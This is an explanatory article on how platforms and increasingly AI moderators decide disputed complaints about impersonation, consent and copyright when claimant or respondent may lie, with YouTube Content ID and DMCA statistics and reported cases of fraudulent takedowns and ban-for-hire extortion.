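# How AI moderators decide disputed complaints when either side may be lying

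## What a disputed complaint is and who decides it

A complaint is a request that an online platform, such as Instagram, YouTube or Amazon, act against somebody else's content or account. For example, a user might report an impersonator, or a brand might send a legal notice about counterfeit handbags. The claimant is the person or firm that files the complaint, and the respondent is the person whose content or account it targets. A complaint is disputed when the respondent denies it. An adjudicator, which may be a person, an AI model or both, then has to choose between two versions of the same events. For years, human reviewers handled most of the cases that simple software could not settle. During 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, took over much of that work.

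### The path of a case

In an invented example, a baker tells Instagram that an account is impersonating the bakery by using its name and photographs. The account holder answers that the two of them founded the bakery together and that the holder has run the account since the first day.

The baker starts by choosing a category from a menu on a form. That category determines which rule the adjudicator will apply. The Integrity Institute (2026), a group of people who work on platform safety, asked Meta to send reports of non-consensual intimate imagery to dedicated human reviewers instead of judging them solely as adult content. A reviewer who applies a nudity rule looks at what the picture shows and doesn't consider whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

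The platform then makes a first decision, often based only on the content and the claimant's word. If it acts, the respondent receives a notice. Angie Nixon, a candidate for the US Senate in Florida, got one during a rally a week before the November 2026 election. Instagram told her that a campaign page "doesn’t follow our Community Standards on account integrity" and gave her until April 25, 2027 to appeal, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). The page was back by the next morning, after the rally had ended.

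The interim measure is what happens to the content, account or money while a dispute is undecided. No interim measure is neutral. If Instagram hides the bakery account for a month, a genuine holder loses a month of orders, but if it leaves the account up and the holder is an impostor, customers keep paying the wrong person.

Under US copyright law, an account holder can answer a complaint with a counter-notice, which can lead to the material being restored. In other disputes, the account holder's first chance to respond is often an appeal, which asks the platform to review a decision it has already made. Platforms limit these appeals. YouTube reviews one per terminated channel, and only within a year of the termination, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes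 the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. They appealed after Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives both sides an internal appeal against a platform's decision, so the baker can also contest a refusal to act. Confusingly, the law calls this appeal a "complaint". The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the appeal shows that the decision was wrong. It must also give reasons for its answer and tell the person about out-of-court settlement, according to the text of Article 20 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

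The last stage is outside review by a court, by the Oversight Board (which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions) or, in the EU, by a certified dispute body. One dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints that platforms removed too much and complaints that they removed too little. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that it had found more than 1,700 platform decisions wrong by late May 2026. By comparison, users had appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms by February, according to the European Commission. Winning may not help much, since dispute bodies cannot bind a platform. Search Engine Journal relays the account of a YouTube creator who won a ruling that the termination of the channel "was not rightful" and was still waiting for YouTube to act on it.

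### Facts that lie outside the post

Much of content moderation is classification, in which a reviewer or a model looks at a post and decides which category it belongs in. Deciding whether a comment contains a slur, for example, requires only the comment itself. The bakery dispute is different because a photograph of a loaf doesn't show who founded the business.

Platforms write this difference into their rules. Meta's *Community Standards* separate content that Meta does not allow from content that "requires additional information or context to enforce on", and Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy has rules of both types. Consent is the hardest example, because the same intimate picture can be a legitimate post or serious abuse depending on an agreement that the picture does not show.

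Meta can't observe consent directly, so it uses indirect signals, such as press coverage of a leak. It relied on media reports when it added a sexualised fake resembling an American public figure to its bank of violating images, but a companion case had no such reports. The Oversight Board objected that this signal doesn't help private individuals, whose leaked pictures never make the news. In another case, the Board ordered Meta to remove a post it had left up, and recommended that Meta also treat signs of AI-generated sexual impersonation as a signal that consent is missing. This signal is better because it can work for private individuals too, but it doesn't settle cases where a former partner posts a genuine photograph and claims to have had permission.

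Disputes over authorship raise the same difficulty. A Pokémon video maker known as SplashPlate lost a YouTube channel after someone else re-uploaded the videos. According to Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*, the automated system mistook the watermarked originals for the stolen copies. A system can compare two videos to establish that they match, but it needs other evidence, such as an upload date or a project file, to tell which came first.

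Judging a quarrel also depends on knowing its history. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* reproduces a May 2026 notice in which a platform told a user it had applied a rule that forbids "retaliatory harassment" but permits counterspeech that does not harass. An adjudicator applying that rule ought to know what the user was replying to. According to the notice, automated systems found the comment and decided the case.

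So the missing facts have to come largely from the parties, who have the most to gain by lying about them. Platforms hold some evidence of their own, such as login records. But reading posts more accurately will not alone make a model better at deciding who owns the bakery.

### Who is lying

The bakery dispute could have arisen in four ways, and the adjudicator would open much the same file each time.

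Both sides may be honest. For example, two friends may have started the business without writing down who owned the name, then fallen out, and each may believe the account is theirs.

If the claimant is honest and the respondent is lying, the holder is a stranger who copied the photographs to collect deposits for cakes and made up the partnership after the report came in.

In the case where the claimant is lying and the respondent is honest, the baker sold the business to the account holder last year, regrets it, and is using the impersonation form to get the followers back.

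Both sides may be lying. For example, the real founder might have closed the bakery and moved away, and two former employees might each be posing as the founder to get control of an account with 40,000 followers.

Both sides in a dispute may be lying. People tend to forget this because, when two stories compete, an adjudicator can easily take a lie on one side as proof of the other. If the holder produces a forged lease, for example, the adjudicator can conclude that the holder is dishonest, but the baker may be lying too.

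For the purpose of penalties, a complaint is false if its filer knows that a material statement in it is untrue. Many complaints are wrong but not false in this sense. A photographer may forget having licensed a picture, or a company's lawyer may confuse two shops with similar names. In the quarrel between the two friends, at least one of them is probably mistaken, but neither has lied. A respondent can also truthfully deny posting something that was posted from their account, because someone else may have taken it over. Constantin reports that Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, and that hackers turned out to have seized the accounts.

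A person can also lie in support of a true claim. Suppose the baker really does own the business but has lost the registration papers, and forges a replacement to be on the safe side. The document is fake, but the account in the complaint is still impersonating the baker. If the adjudicator rejects the complaint because of the forgery, the account stays up and customers keep losing their deposits. The adjudicator therefore has to decide what to do about the account separately from what to do about the forger.

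### Two kinds of error

An adjudicator makes a wrongful removal when it acts against a respondent who broke no rule. According to the published account, this is how SplashPlate's channel was lost. An adjudicator makes a wrongful refusal when it leaves a true complaint without remedy, as Meta did when it left up the sexualised post in the Oversight Board case.

A platform that keeps the same method of judging complaints can reduce one of these only by accepting more of the other. Suppose it receives 1,000 disputed complaints, of which 600 are true and 400 are not. The adjudicator scores each from 0 to 100 for how likely it seems to be true, and the platform acts on every complaint at or above a cut-off. The figures are invented, but any imperfect scoring produces the same pattern.

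| Cut-off score | True complaints acted on | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 570 | 30 | 160 |
| 50 | 510 | 90 | 80 |
| 70 | 420 | 180 | 32 |
| 90 | 240 | 360 | 4 |

Raising the cut-off from 50 to 70 prevents wrong decisions against 48 innocent respondents, but it also means rejecting true complaints from 90 more claimants. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

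According to TechRound, violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09% of viewed content on Facebook in early 2025, and Meta attributed part of the rise to tuning its automated filters to reduce false takedowns. This was ordinary moderation, not two-party disputes, but in both cases reducing wrongful removals can leave more harmful content up.

Only better evidence or better judgement lowers the numbers in both columns at once. Meta claims its new models do this, making 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catching 10% more violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content in a quarter, but hardly any of that content was ever in dispute, so the percentage is little help in predicting how a case like the baker's would go.

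### Who decides now

Meta has publicly gone furthest in automating review. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps, wherever the AI consistently beat existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. By June, about half of the review requests that people used to handle were going to language models, and Meta wanted to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. These figures come from the *Financial Times*, as cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. They cover review requests in general, so the models' share of disputed complaints could be higher or lower.

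Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Those decisions are a sensible source of examples, but a model can also learn the reviewers' bad habits from them. Some employees have complained that the move to AI moderation is going too fast and that Meta has too few ways of measuring how well the models do. Meta disputes this.

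In the March announcement, Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts. Users doubt this, and more than 60,000 have signed a petition asking, among other things, for a human to review appeals. Constantin describes the Hansons' appeal as automated. Meta's spokesman answered that older tools had banned the five accounts that the *New York Times* asked about. That may well be true, but it doesn't address who reviews the appeals.

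A large enough respondent can get a human to review its case. After Brazil's electoral court intervened in October 2026, Meta told the court that a human would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, Wallace reports. In the same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. It first blamed unusually high activity, and a day later said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the company needs a day to work out why its software acted, the respondent has little to reply to.

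YouTube describes a more cautious arrangement. It says its systems may decide alone when they are highly confident, but usually pass the content to a trained reviewer. For videos that users have flagged, it says it acts only after human review, except on spam and re-uploads of material it has already judged. YouTube also says a human hears every appeal, which some creators find hard to believe. One creator, whose post Esports News UK reproduces, had an appeal rejected in five minutes, which suggests that any human review was brief.

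In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without any human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. Most of these removals probably had no claimant, since TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* for late 2025 describes the vast majority of its enforcement as proactive. The 94.1% is therefore not the share of complaints that machines decide. A removal becomes a dispute when the uploader appeals, and then TikTok is both the accuser and the judge. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million official explanations of moderation decisions from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically, but that figure also covers all decisions, not only contested ones.

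Among marketplaces, Amazon comes closer to the right measure. The data it defines for its EU stores include the number of illegal-content notices it processed by automated means and the share of notices it found valid. Amazon also acts before anyone complains. It says its early-warning system once blocked infringing listings eight days before the brand owner shared its intellectual property with the company.

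How far this can go depends partly on law. EFF, a US digital rights group, wants human moderators to decide every appeal. Article 20 of the EU's DSA requires only that platforms decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that these words seem to allow people to supervise the system at a high level without examining each case. If that reading is right, a model could decide the baker's appeal in the EU without anyone examining it.

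## Copyright claims, disputes and counter-notices

A platform can't tell from a video who owns the rights to its soundtrack. In 1998 the US Congress created a procedure that lets platforms handle copyright disputes without deciding that question. Under this procedure, and another that YouTube later built alongside it, the platform passes a dispute back and forth between claimant and respondent until one of them gives up or goes to court. YouTube publishes figures for nearly every step, so copyright is a good place to see what happens when a platform handles millions of disputes and tries not to decide who is right.

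### Notice and counter-notice

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) sets out the legal procedure and protects a platform from having to pay for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions, such as promptly removing material when a rightsholder complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* notes that platforms don't have to act on a notice. But a platform that ignores notices risks paying damages for its users' infringing uploads.

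Suppose the baker posts a video about wedding cakes, and a photographer complains that it uses the photographer's pictures. The notice must include a signature and contact details, and identify both the pictures and the video. The photographer must also state that the information in the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that nobody authorised the use. But the photographer swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner of the rights. The photographer doesn't have to prove ownership or have registered the copyright.

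The platform then takes the video down and tells the baker. Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a platform that removes material in good faith is not liable to anyone for the removal, even if the material turns out not to infringe copyright. For material that users stored on the service, the platform keeps this protection only if it also notifies the user and handles any counter-notice properly.

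If the baker does nothing, the video stays down. To get it back, the baker has to send a signed counter-notice that identifies the video and says where it appeared. It must also contain the baker's name, address and telephone number, and the baker's consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. And the baker must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. So the baker swears to a belief about the dispute itself, while the photographer swore only to being the right person to complain. (Either of them can owe damages for a knowing lie about the infringement.)

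The platform sends the photographer a copy of the counter-notice, including the baker's details. Without a counter-notice, a claimant who wanted to identify an anonymous uploader would have to ask a court clerk for a subpoena and swear that the purpose was to protect a copyright. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* says that uploaders worried about disclosing personal information can have a lawyer or other representative file for them, an option that helps a media company more than a teenager.

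The platform must then restore the video between 10 and 14 business days after it received the counter-notice, unless the photographer reports having filed a lawsuit to stop the infringement. If the counter-notice arrives on a Monday, the video comes back on the Monday two weeks later at the earliest. Keeping the video down in the meantime favours the claimant, however weak the complaint is. If the video is about this weekend's election, the delay amounts to the uploader losing the case.

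Suing is a big step for the photographer too. The owner of a US work can send a notice without registering the copyright, but must register it before going to federal court. The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal for disputes worth up to $30,000, is a cheaper option. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, filing a claim there is enough to keep a video down if the uploader is based in the United States.

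Nobody at the platform has to work out who took the pictures. That is sensible in one way, since the platform has no good means of finding out, but it means the outcome depends on which party is more willing to go to court. A lying photographer will win if the baker is frightened of a lawsuit, and so will a lying baker who doesn't care about perjury if the photographer can't afford a lawyer.

### Samantha Shokin's recording

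In October 2026, Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, found that a 50-second video of her singing "Bre Petrunko", a traditional Bulgarian song, had disappeared from YouTube. It had drawn about 125,000 views in four years. Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright. YouTube took the video down and put a strike against her channel.

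Shokin had better evidence than most respondents do. She still had the original recordings, and Loopmasters, which had sold her voice in a sample pack without knowing whose it was, had apologised and was paying her royalties. Media Nov's website dates the company to 1996, but Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) found that the Irish company register lists its incorporation as October 2025, years after Shokin made the recording.

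She filed two counter-notices. YouTube rejected both, saying it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing, and suggested that she contact the copyright holder. Media Nov didn't answer her emails, and its phone line didn't seem to work. Because YouTube never accepted a counter-notice, the ten-day period never started and Media Nov never had to choose between suing and giving up.

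After the counter-notices failed, a journalist from 404 Media, the outlet Gault writes for, got in touch by email, and Media Nov asked Shokin for audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew the request, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views", according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). YouTube restored the video about a day later.

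The complaint looks like a bad one, but it may not be plain fraud. Media Nov said it held "certain rights" in the musical content, which isn't absurd, because the composer Philip Koutev popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. Anybody may sing a traditional song, but a modern arrangement can have its own copyright, and a singer who owns her recording can still infringe the arrangement she sings. Media Nov never told 404 Media which work in its catalogue had triggered the complaint, so outsiders can't check, and the company may not know either. Its website advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises music. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer who spoke to 404 Media, suspected that the company files requests automatically and takes down far more than it has a right to.

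Counter-notices are meant for questions like the one about Koutev's arrangement, because they force the claimant to take the argument to court or drop it. YouTube's screening prevented that. YouTube said in its transparency report for the second half of 2023 that it can't determine who owns a work because "we are not a court of law". Yet it judges whether a counter-notice clearly explains why the uploader has the rights, and rejects those that don't. Section 512 doesn't require a counter-notice to include that explanation.

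In this screening, YouTube refused 75.8% of counter-notices for removals requested in those six months and forwarded 21.4% to the claimant. By contrast, it took down the video in 86.3% of the removal requests that came through its public webform. Bias may not fully explain this gap. YouTube's examples partly support that view, since one uploader argued only that they had credited the copyright owner, and another left out a postal address.

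The published figures don't separate hopeless counter-notices like these from ones like Shokin's, so nobody outside YouTube can tell how many people with a decent case it turns away. Novaknown reports that Steiner said many platforms put a video back when the uploader asserts a right to it, because this carries no risk for them. This slightly understates the risk, since Section 512 protects a platform that restores material after the waiting period, but its protection is less certain for one that restores it sooner.

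### Content ID

Most copyright complaints on YouTube never become takedown notices under section 512. In 2025, 99.48% of copyright actions on YouTube went through Content ID, its automated matching system, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

Rightsholders approved by YouTube give its Content ID system reference files, such as songs. The system makes a fingerprint of each file, a compact description of how it sounds or looks, and searches users' uploads for the same pattern. A match usually produces a claim automatically, but it doesn't prove that the claimant owns the material. The claim can block the video, track its viewing figures or send its advertising revenue to the rightsholder. Rightsholders took this revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025.

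YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a Content ID claim affects the video but usually not the channel, whereas a valid removal request results in a copyright strike, and enough strikes can get the channel terminated.

Suppose the baker's cake video plays a song that the baker has licensed, and the record label claims the video anyway. If the baker files a dispute, the label has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or send a formal removal request. If the label does nothing, the claim expires. So the claimant rules on the dispute over its own claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* justifies this by saying that YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine what counts as fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

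If the label reinstates the claim, the baker may appeal. The label then has seven days to either let the claim go or send a removal request, which is a legal document. If it sends one, the baker can file a counter-notice. The case then follows section 512, and the label can keep the video down only by suing.

Each step of the dispute process makes it harder for a claimant to insist on a bad claim, but it also increases the risk to the respondent, because an appeal can end in a strike. The label can schedule the removal for seven days later, and the baker can avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video in that time. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* warns that an uploader who cancels an appeal cannot appeal the same claim again.

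If the label uses all its time and the baker always answers the same day, the process takes at least 51 days: 30 for the dispute, 7 for the appeal and 14 for the counter-notice. When a claim blocks the video, an eligible uploader can skip the dispute, which cuts the total to 21 days but means risking a strike sooner.

YouTube treats the two sides more evenly over revenue than over removed videos. If both want to earn from the video, YouTube holds the revenue during the dispute and pays the winner at the end. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds all revenue since the claim began. If the uploader disputes later, it holds revenue only from the day of the dispute. A baker who notices the claim after three weeks is probably too late to have YouTube hold the revenue from the days when a new video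 earns the most.

At each step, one party has to act or lose. The table shows how many of every million claims reached each step, based on YouTube's counts for the second half of 2023.

| Step | Claims per million | Who must act next | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claim | 1,000,000 | Uploader | The claim stays |
| Dispute | 4,114 | Claimant, within 30 days | The claim expires |
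| Appeal | 176 | Claimant, within 7 days | The claim expires |
| Removal after a failed appeal | 13 | Uploader | The video stays down |
| Counter-notice | 3 | Claimant, within 10 business days | The video returns, if YouTube accepted the counter-notice |

About half of the appeals in the table skipped the dispute step. Uploaders left more than 99.5% of claims unchallenged, so the matching software made the only decision on them.

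### What the 2025 figures add up to

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025. Only 4,454 rightsholders made them, an average of about 562,000 each. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, down from 70% in 2024. That gives

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million claims reversed,

and 8.66 million out of 2.5 billion is about 0.35%. Uploaders also won 75% of the appeals they filed after losing a dispute, but appeals hardly move the total. In the second half of 2023, successful appeals added only 3.5% to the number of successful disputes.

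TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that uploaders typically win disputes because the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer in time. In those cases, no human or machine judge has compared the two sides and decided for the uploader.

In 2025, uploaders filed counter-notices against 9.9% of removals made through the public webform, 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. They filed a little over 267,000 counter-notices, which implies about 2.7 million removals. One reason for the higher rate may be that a removal and a strike hurt uploaders more than lost advertising revenue, so more of them contest it. Another may be that anybody can use the webform and it attracts worse complaints.

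YouTube's figures for late 2023 help a little to separate these explanations. Counter-notices followed 7.5% of removals through the webform, but only 1.5% of removals through the Enterprise Webform, which is available to fewer claimants. The uploader loses the video either way, so the fivefold difference can't come from the size of the penalty. It probably reflects the quality of the complaints, though the two tools may also be used against different kinds of uploader.

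In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of claims made by hand and 0.54% of automated claims. Rightsholders presumably make claims by hand when the software has missed something, and those are likely to be the harder cases, such as a short clip inside a review. The difference in dispute rates therefore doesn't mean that software is twice as accurate as people.

Very few disputes reach court. In 2025, 10,698 Content ID claims, about four in a million, reached the stage where the claimant had to sue to keep the video down. Fewer than 1% of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit. The other claimants may have been bluffing, but a claimant with a good case may also decide that a video with 3,000 views isn't worth a lawyer's fee.

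The lawsuit rate is also hard to interpret because YouTube screens counter-notices before forwarding them to claimants. In its report on late 2023, YouTube gave lawsuits as a share of all counter-notices submitted, including those it never forwarded. A claimant has no reason to sue over a counter-notice that YouTube has already refused. If YouTube forwarded about a fifth of the counter-notices at this stage, as it did overall, a lawsuit rate of just under 1% of those submitted would be nearly 5% of those forwarded.

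### Why 0.35% is not the error rate

Let *d* be the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *w* the share of disputed claims that are wrong, and *u* the share of undisputed claims that are wrong. The error rate for all claims is then

*E* = *d* × *w* + (1 − *d*) × *u*.

In YouTube's figures, *d* is 0.0051, so the first term would add only about half a percentage point to the error rate even if every disputed claim were wrong. The error rate therefore depends almost entirely on *u*, which the dispute figures don't measure. Quoting 0.35% as the error rate assumes that *u* is zero, meaning that no uploader in 2025 left a wrong claim undisputed.

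Here is how much that assumption matters, if *w* equals the 67.42% of disputes that uploaders won:

| Wrong share of undisputed claims (invented) | Wrong claims nobody disputed | Error rate for all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 0.45% |
| 1% | 25 million | 1.3% |
| 5% | 125 million | 5.3% |

The value of *w* is also uncertain. A label may release a correct claim because the video earns very little, or because the person who handles disputes was away for a month. Or it may reinstate a wrong claim, since it is judging its own case. These errors push *w* in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

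Estimating *u* requires checking a random sample of complaints, including those that nobody objected to. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield did roughly this in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They examined 1,826 removal requests, drawn at random from about 108 million that rightsholders had sent over six months in 2013, nearly all of them to Google Search. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly didn't match the work that the claimant said it copied. In all, 28.4% had some feature that raised questions about their validity, including requests that were merely vague. The study is old and provides little evidence about Content ID, where the matching works differently. But 4.2% is much higher than 0.35%, and it covers only errors that are obvious from comparing the two works, not cases where the uploader had a licence that couldn't be seen from the request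 or the web page.

The owners of those web pages had less chance to object than YouTube's users have. The duty in section 512 to notify the user and restore the material covers what subscribers store on a service, but not links in search results, so a shop whose page is removed from Google's results may never learn why. Google processed its five billionth removal request for Search in 2021, and an update to its public records in September 2025 added another 2.1 billion web addresses, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Search's DMCA Transparency Report Resumes, Adds 2.1 Billion 'Pirate' URLs*.

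YouTube views its low dispute rate optimistically and presents the high success rate of disputes as evidence that its process offers "real recourse" to uploaders who need it. Much of this is plausible, because someone who uploads a hit song knows who owns it and has nothing to dispute if the claim is correct.

EFF, writing about the figures for the first half of 2021, argued that creators don't dispute claims because they are afraid. A dispute can lead to a removal request, which leads to a strike, and enough strikes can end a channel that someone depends on for income. EFF described a music reviewer who accepts every claim and gives up most or all of the direct income from the videos, because the alternative is months of fighting. Platforms likewise told Urban and her colleagues that counter-notices were rare and that users found the process intimidating.

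YouTube's later figures give EFF's argument some support. In the second half of 2023, 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute didn't appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Once an uploader appeals, the claimant can no longer simply reinstate the claim and must send a removal request to maintain it. Only 13,486 of the 179,008 appeals in that period, about 7.5%, ended in a forced removal, which suggests that the fear of a strike is greater than the risk. In another 68,347, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Fear of a strike would explain this, but so would uploaders knowing they were in the wrong, so the figures can't settle the argument.

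Some uploaders who have done nothing wrong and aren't afraid to dispute a claim still don't, because removing the music is easier. YouTube checks videos during upload and warns about likely claims, so an uploader can cut the song before anyone sees the video. After publication, they can still mute or replace it. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that in November 2026 YouTube extended a tool that generates four instrumental tracks to replace a claimed song. The tool is available in most countries outside the European Economic Area, and the claim disappears once the new music has fully replaced the old. A baker with a valid licence might well replace the song, because it takes a few minutes and a dispute can take a month. YouTube would then count the label's mistaken claim as unchallenged in its statistics.

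## Who files false complaints and false denials

Some people knowingly file false complaints. They may do so to ruin a competitor, collect a ransom, hide a newspaper article or drive somebody off the internet, and some do it for paying clients they have never met. Respondents lie too, usually to keep something they aren't entitled to. There is much more evidence about lying claimants, mostly because journalists, and occasionally the platforms, have looked for them.

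### Competitors

Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, accusing them of using false copyright complaints to get rival T-shirt sellers' pages removed from its search results, so that shoppers would find other sellers instead. According to Google, they used at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, and it suspected that their notices against another half a million were also fraudulent. They gave fake names in every request that Google had investigated. In some requests they posed as Amazon, Taylor Swift or the Philadelphia Eagles, and in one they claimed to represent Elon Musk over a T-shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician".

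The scheme relied on Google taking claimants at their word. Google told the court that it often has to, because it receives notices against more than 600 million addresses a year. The 117,000 addresses are about 0.02% of one year's total, and the men spread their notices over several years, so even a fraud this large would hardly show up in the overall figures.

Neither man answered the lawsuit, so in September 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). It permanently banned the two men from sending false notices and from opening Google accounts. Google had originally sued for damages too, but it sought no money when it asked for the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. Because nobody defended the case, nobody cross-examined Google's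 evidence. The ban also seems unlikely to stop someone who has already used dozens of accounts and false names from opening another account.

One person can commit this kind of fraud. Shopify, which hosts online shops, sued an Orlando resident for allegedly sending dozens of takedown notices under four spellings of one name (Shopify, 2023). TorrentFreak's *Shopify Files Fresh Lawsuit over DMCA Takedown Harassment* reports that the alleged motive was again commercial.

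### The Dog Book lawsuit

Two Miami companies, one trading as The Dog Book and the other called Remus Collection, sell photo books about dog breeds for $120 each. Van der Sar reported in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* in November 2026 that The Dog Book had sued Remus Collection in a Florida federal court, along with a vendor it accuses of selling account bans. The version below is The Dog Book's. No court has tested the allegations, and the defendants have yet to appear.

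In August, Remus accused The Dog Book of infringing its copyrights. The Dog Book disputed this and asked whether a person or an AI tool had written the text on Remus's website. The Dog Book says Remus never answered. Instead, one of Remus's principals and others asked their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book for fraud, and on September 7 Instagram suspended the account, citing its account integrity standards. Remus's lawyer then agreed in writing that Remus would stop calling The Dog Book a scam. A day later, Instagram disabled The Dog Book's replacement account.

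The followers who reported The Dog Book may not have lied, since someone who trusts Remus could honestly believe that its rival was a fraud. A campaign can therefore produce hundreds of wrong complaints even if only the organiser is lying, or if nobody is lying because the organiser believes the accusation too.

In early October, Meta received six copyright notices against The Dog Book's pictures of dogs. All six named "The dog book" as the owner of the pictures, so the company seemed to be reporting itself. Meta still acted on the notices. A reviewer could have thought the real Dog Book had sent them to report an impostor, much as the baker reported the bakery account.

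A man calling himself Ashmit Ashmit then contacted The Dog Book. He said that he had filed the copyright strikes and that a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company banned from Facebook and Instagram. He offered to withdraw the strikes if The Dog Book took its pages offline for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee. The Dog Book took its pages down one weekend but put them back early. The man complained that 18 hours hadn't been enough to get him paid and threatened to take down the Instagram account.

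The Dog Book also asked who the client was. When it listed Remus and its principals, the man answered "Yes". He later forwarded messages about the job, including one specifying that the payment was for a definitive ban. I don't consider this strong evidence against Remus.

The Dog Book supplied the names, and the man confirmed them with a "Yes." He had just offered to cheat his own client and wanted The Dog Book's cooperation. He may have been telling the truth, and payment records could prove it, but his answer alone doesn't establish who hired him.

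The Dog Book says the campaign has continued. In recent weeks, somebody reported its Facebook accounts more than 400 times for sexually explicit content. The company says the accounts show dogs, books about dogs and ordinary marketing. This allegation is the easiest in the dispute to check, because an adjudicator only has to look at the pictures. The Dog Book puts its losses at more than $600,000 and is suing for false advertising, defamation and misrepresentation under the DMCA, among other claims. TorrentFreak knows of no earlier US lawsuit against a vendor for selling takedowns and suspensions as a service.

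### Extortionists and ban sellers

Other vendors also charge both the client and the target. ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who claimed to have made about $300,000 from banning and restoring accounts. Jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals hired OBN. After a ban, OBN often offered to restore the account for as much as $5,000, and might then get it banned again.

Extortion works because platforms can act on a report quickly but are slow to correct a mistake. Kristian Murphy, a music manager, lost an Instagram account hours after OBN threatened it. The account had been earning $15,000 to $20,000 a month, so $5,000 was between a week and ten days' earnings. If an appeal takes a month, paying can make sense even for a victim who is certain to win.

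Paying often fails, though. Danii Banks, a model with close to 8 million followers, told ProPublica that OBN extorted thousands of dollars from her and that her account stayed down. Air Mail's *Hijacking the Influencers* (2024) reports that some victims paid up to $10,000. One scammer told a victim they could instead recommend him on Instagram as someone who restores suspended accounts. Testimonials for such people may therefore come from their victims.

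Meta acknowledges that OBN had short-term success in getting accounts removed, and says it took down dozens of accounts linked to OBN. But Meta also says OBN mostly conned people by claiming powers it didn't have. Both may be true. If Instagram bans an account for its own reasons, a scammer can take credit and demand money, and the victim will then sincerely blame the ban on a false report.

Copyright strikes are useful to extortionists because enough strikes can close an account, and the claimant can offer to withdraw them. SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) describes scammers holding the accounts of several creators in India to ransom this way. YouTube sued a man over false strikes against makers of Minecraft videos, and he settled by paying $25,000 and apologising, according to the Allard School of Law.

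Creators have also taken the problem to the Delhi High Court. Pushkar Raj Thakur, who makes finance videos, and Neeraj Joshi allege that strangers passed off copies of their videos as older than the originals, then claimed ownership through Rights Manager, Meta's copyright tool (Bar and Bench, *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright*). Thakur says Meta refused him access to the tool.

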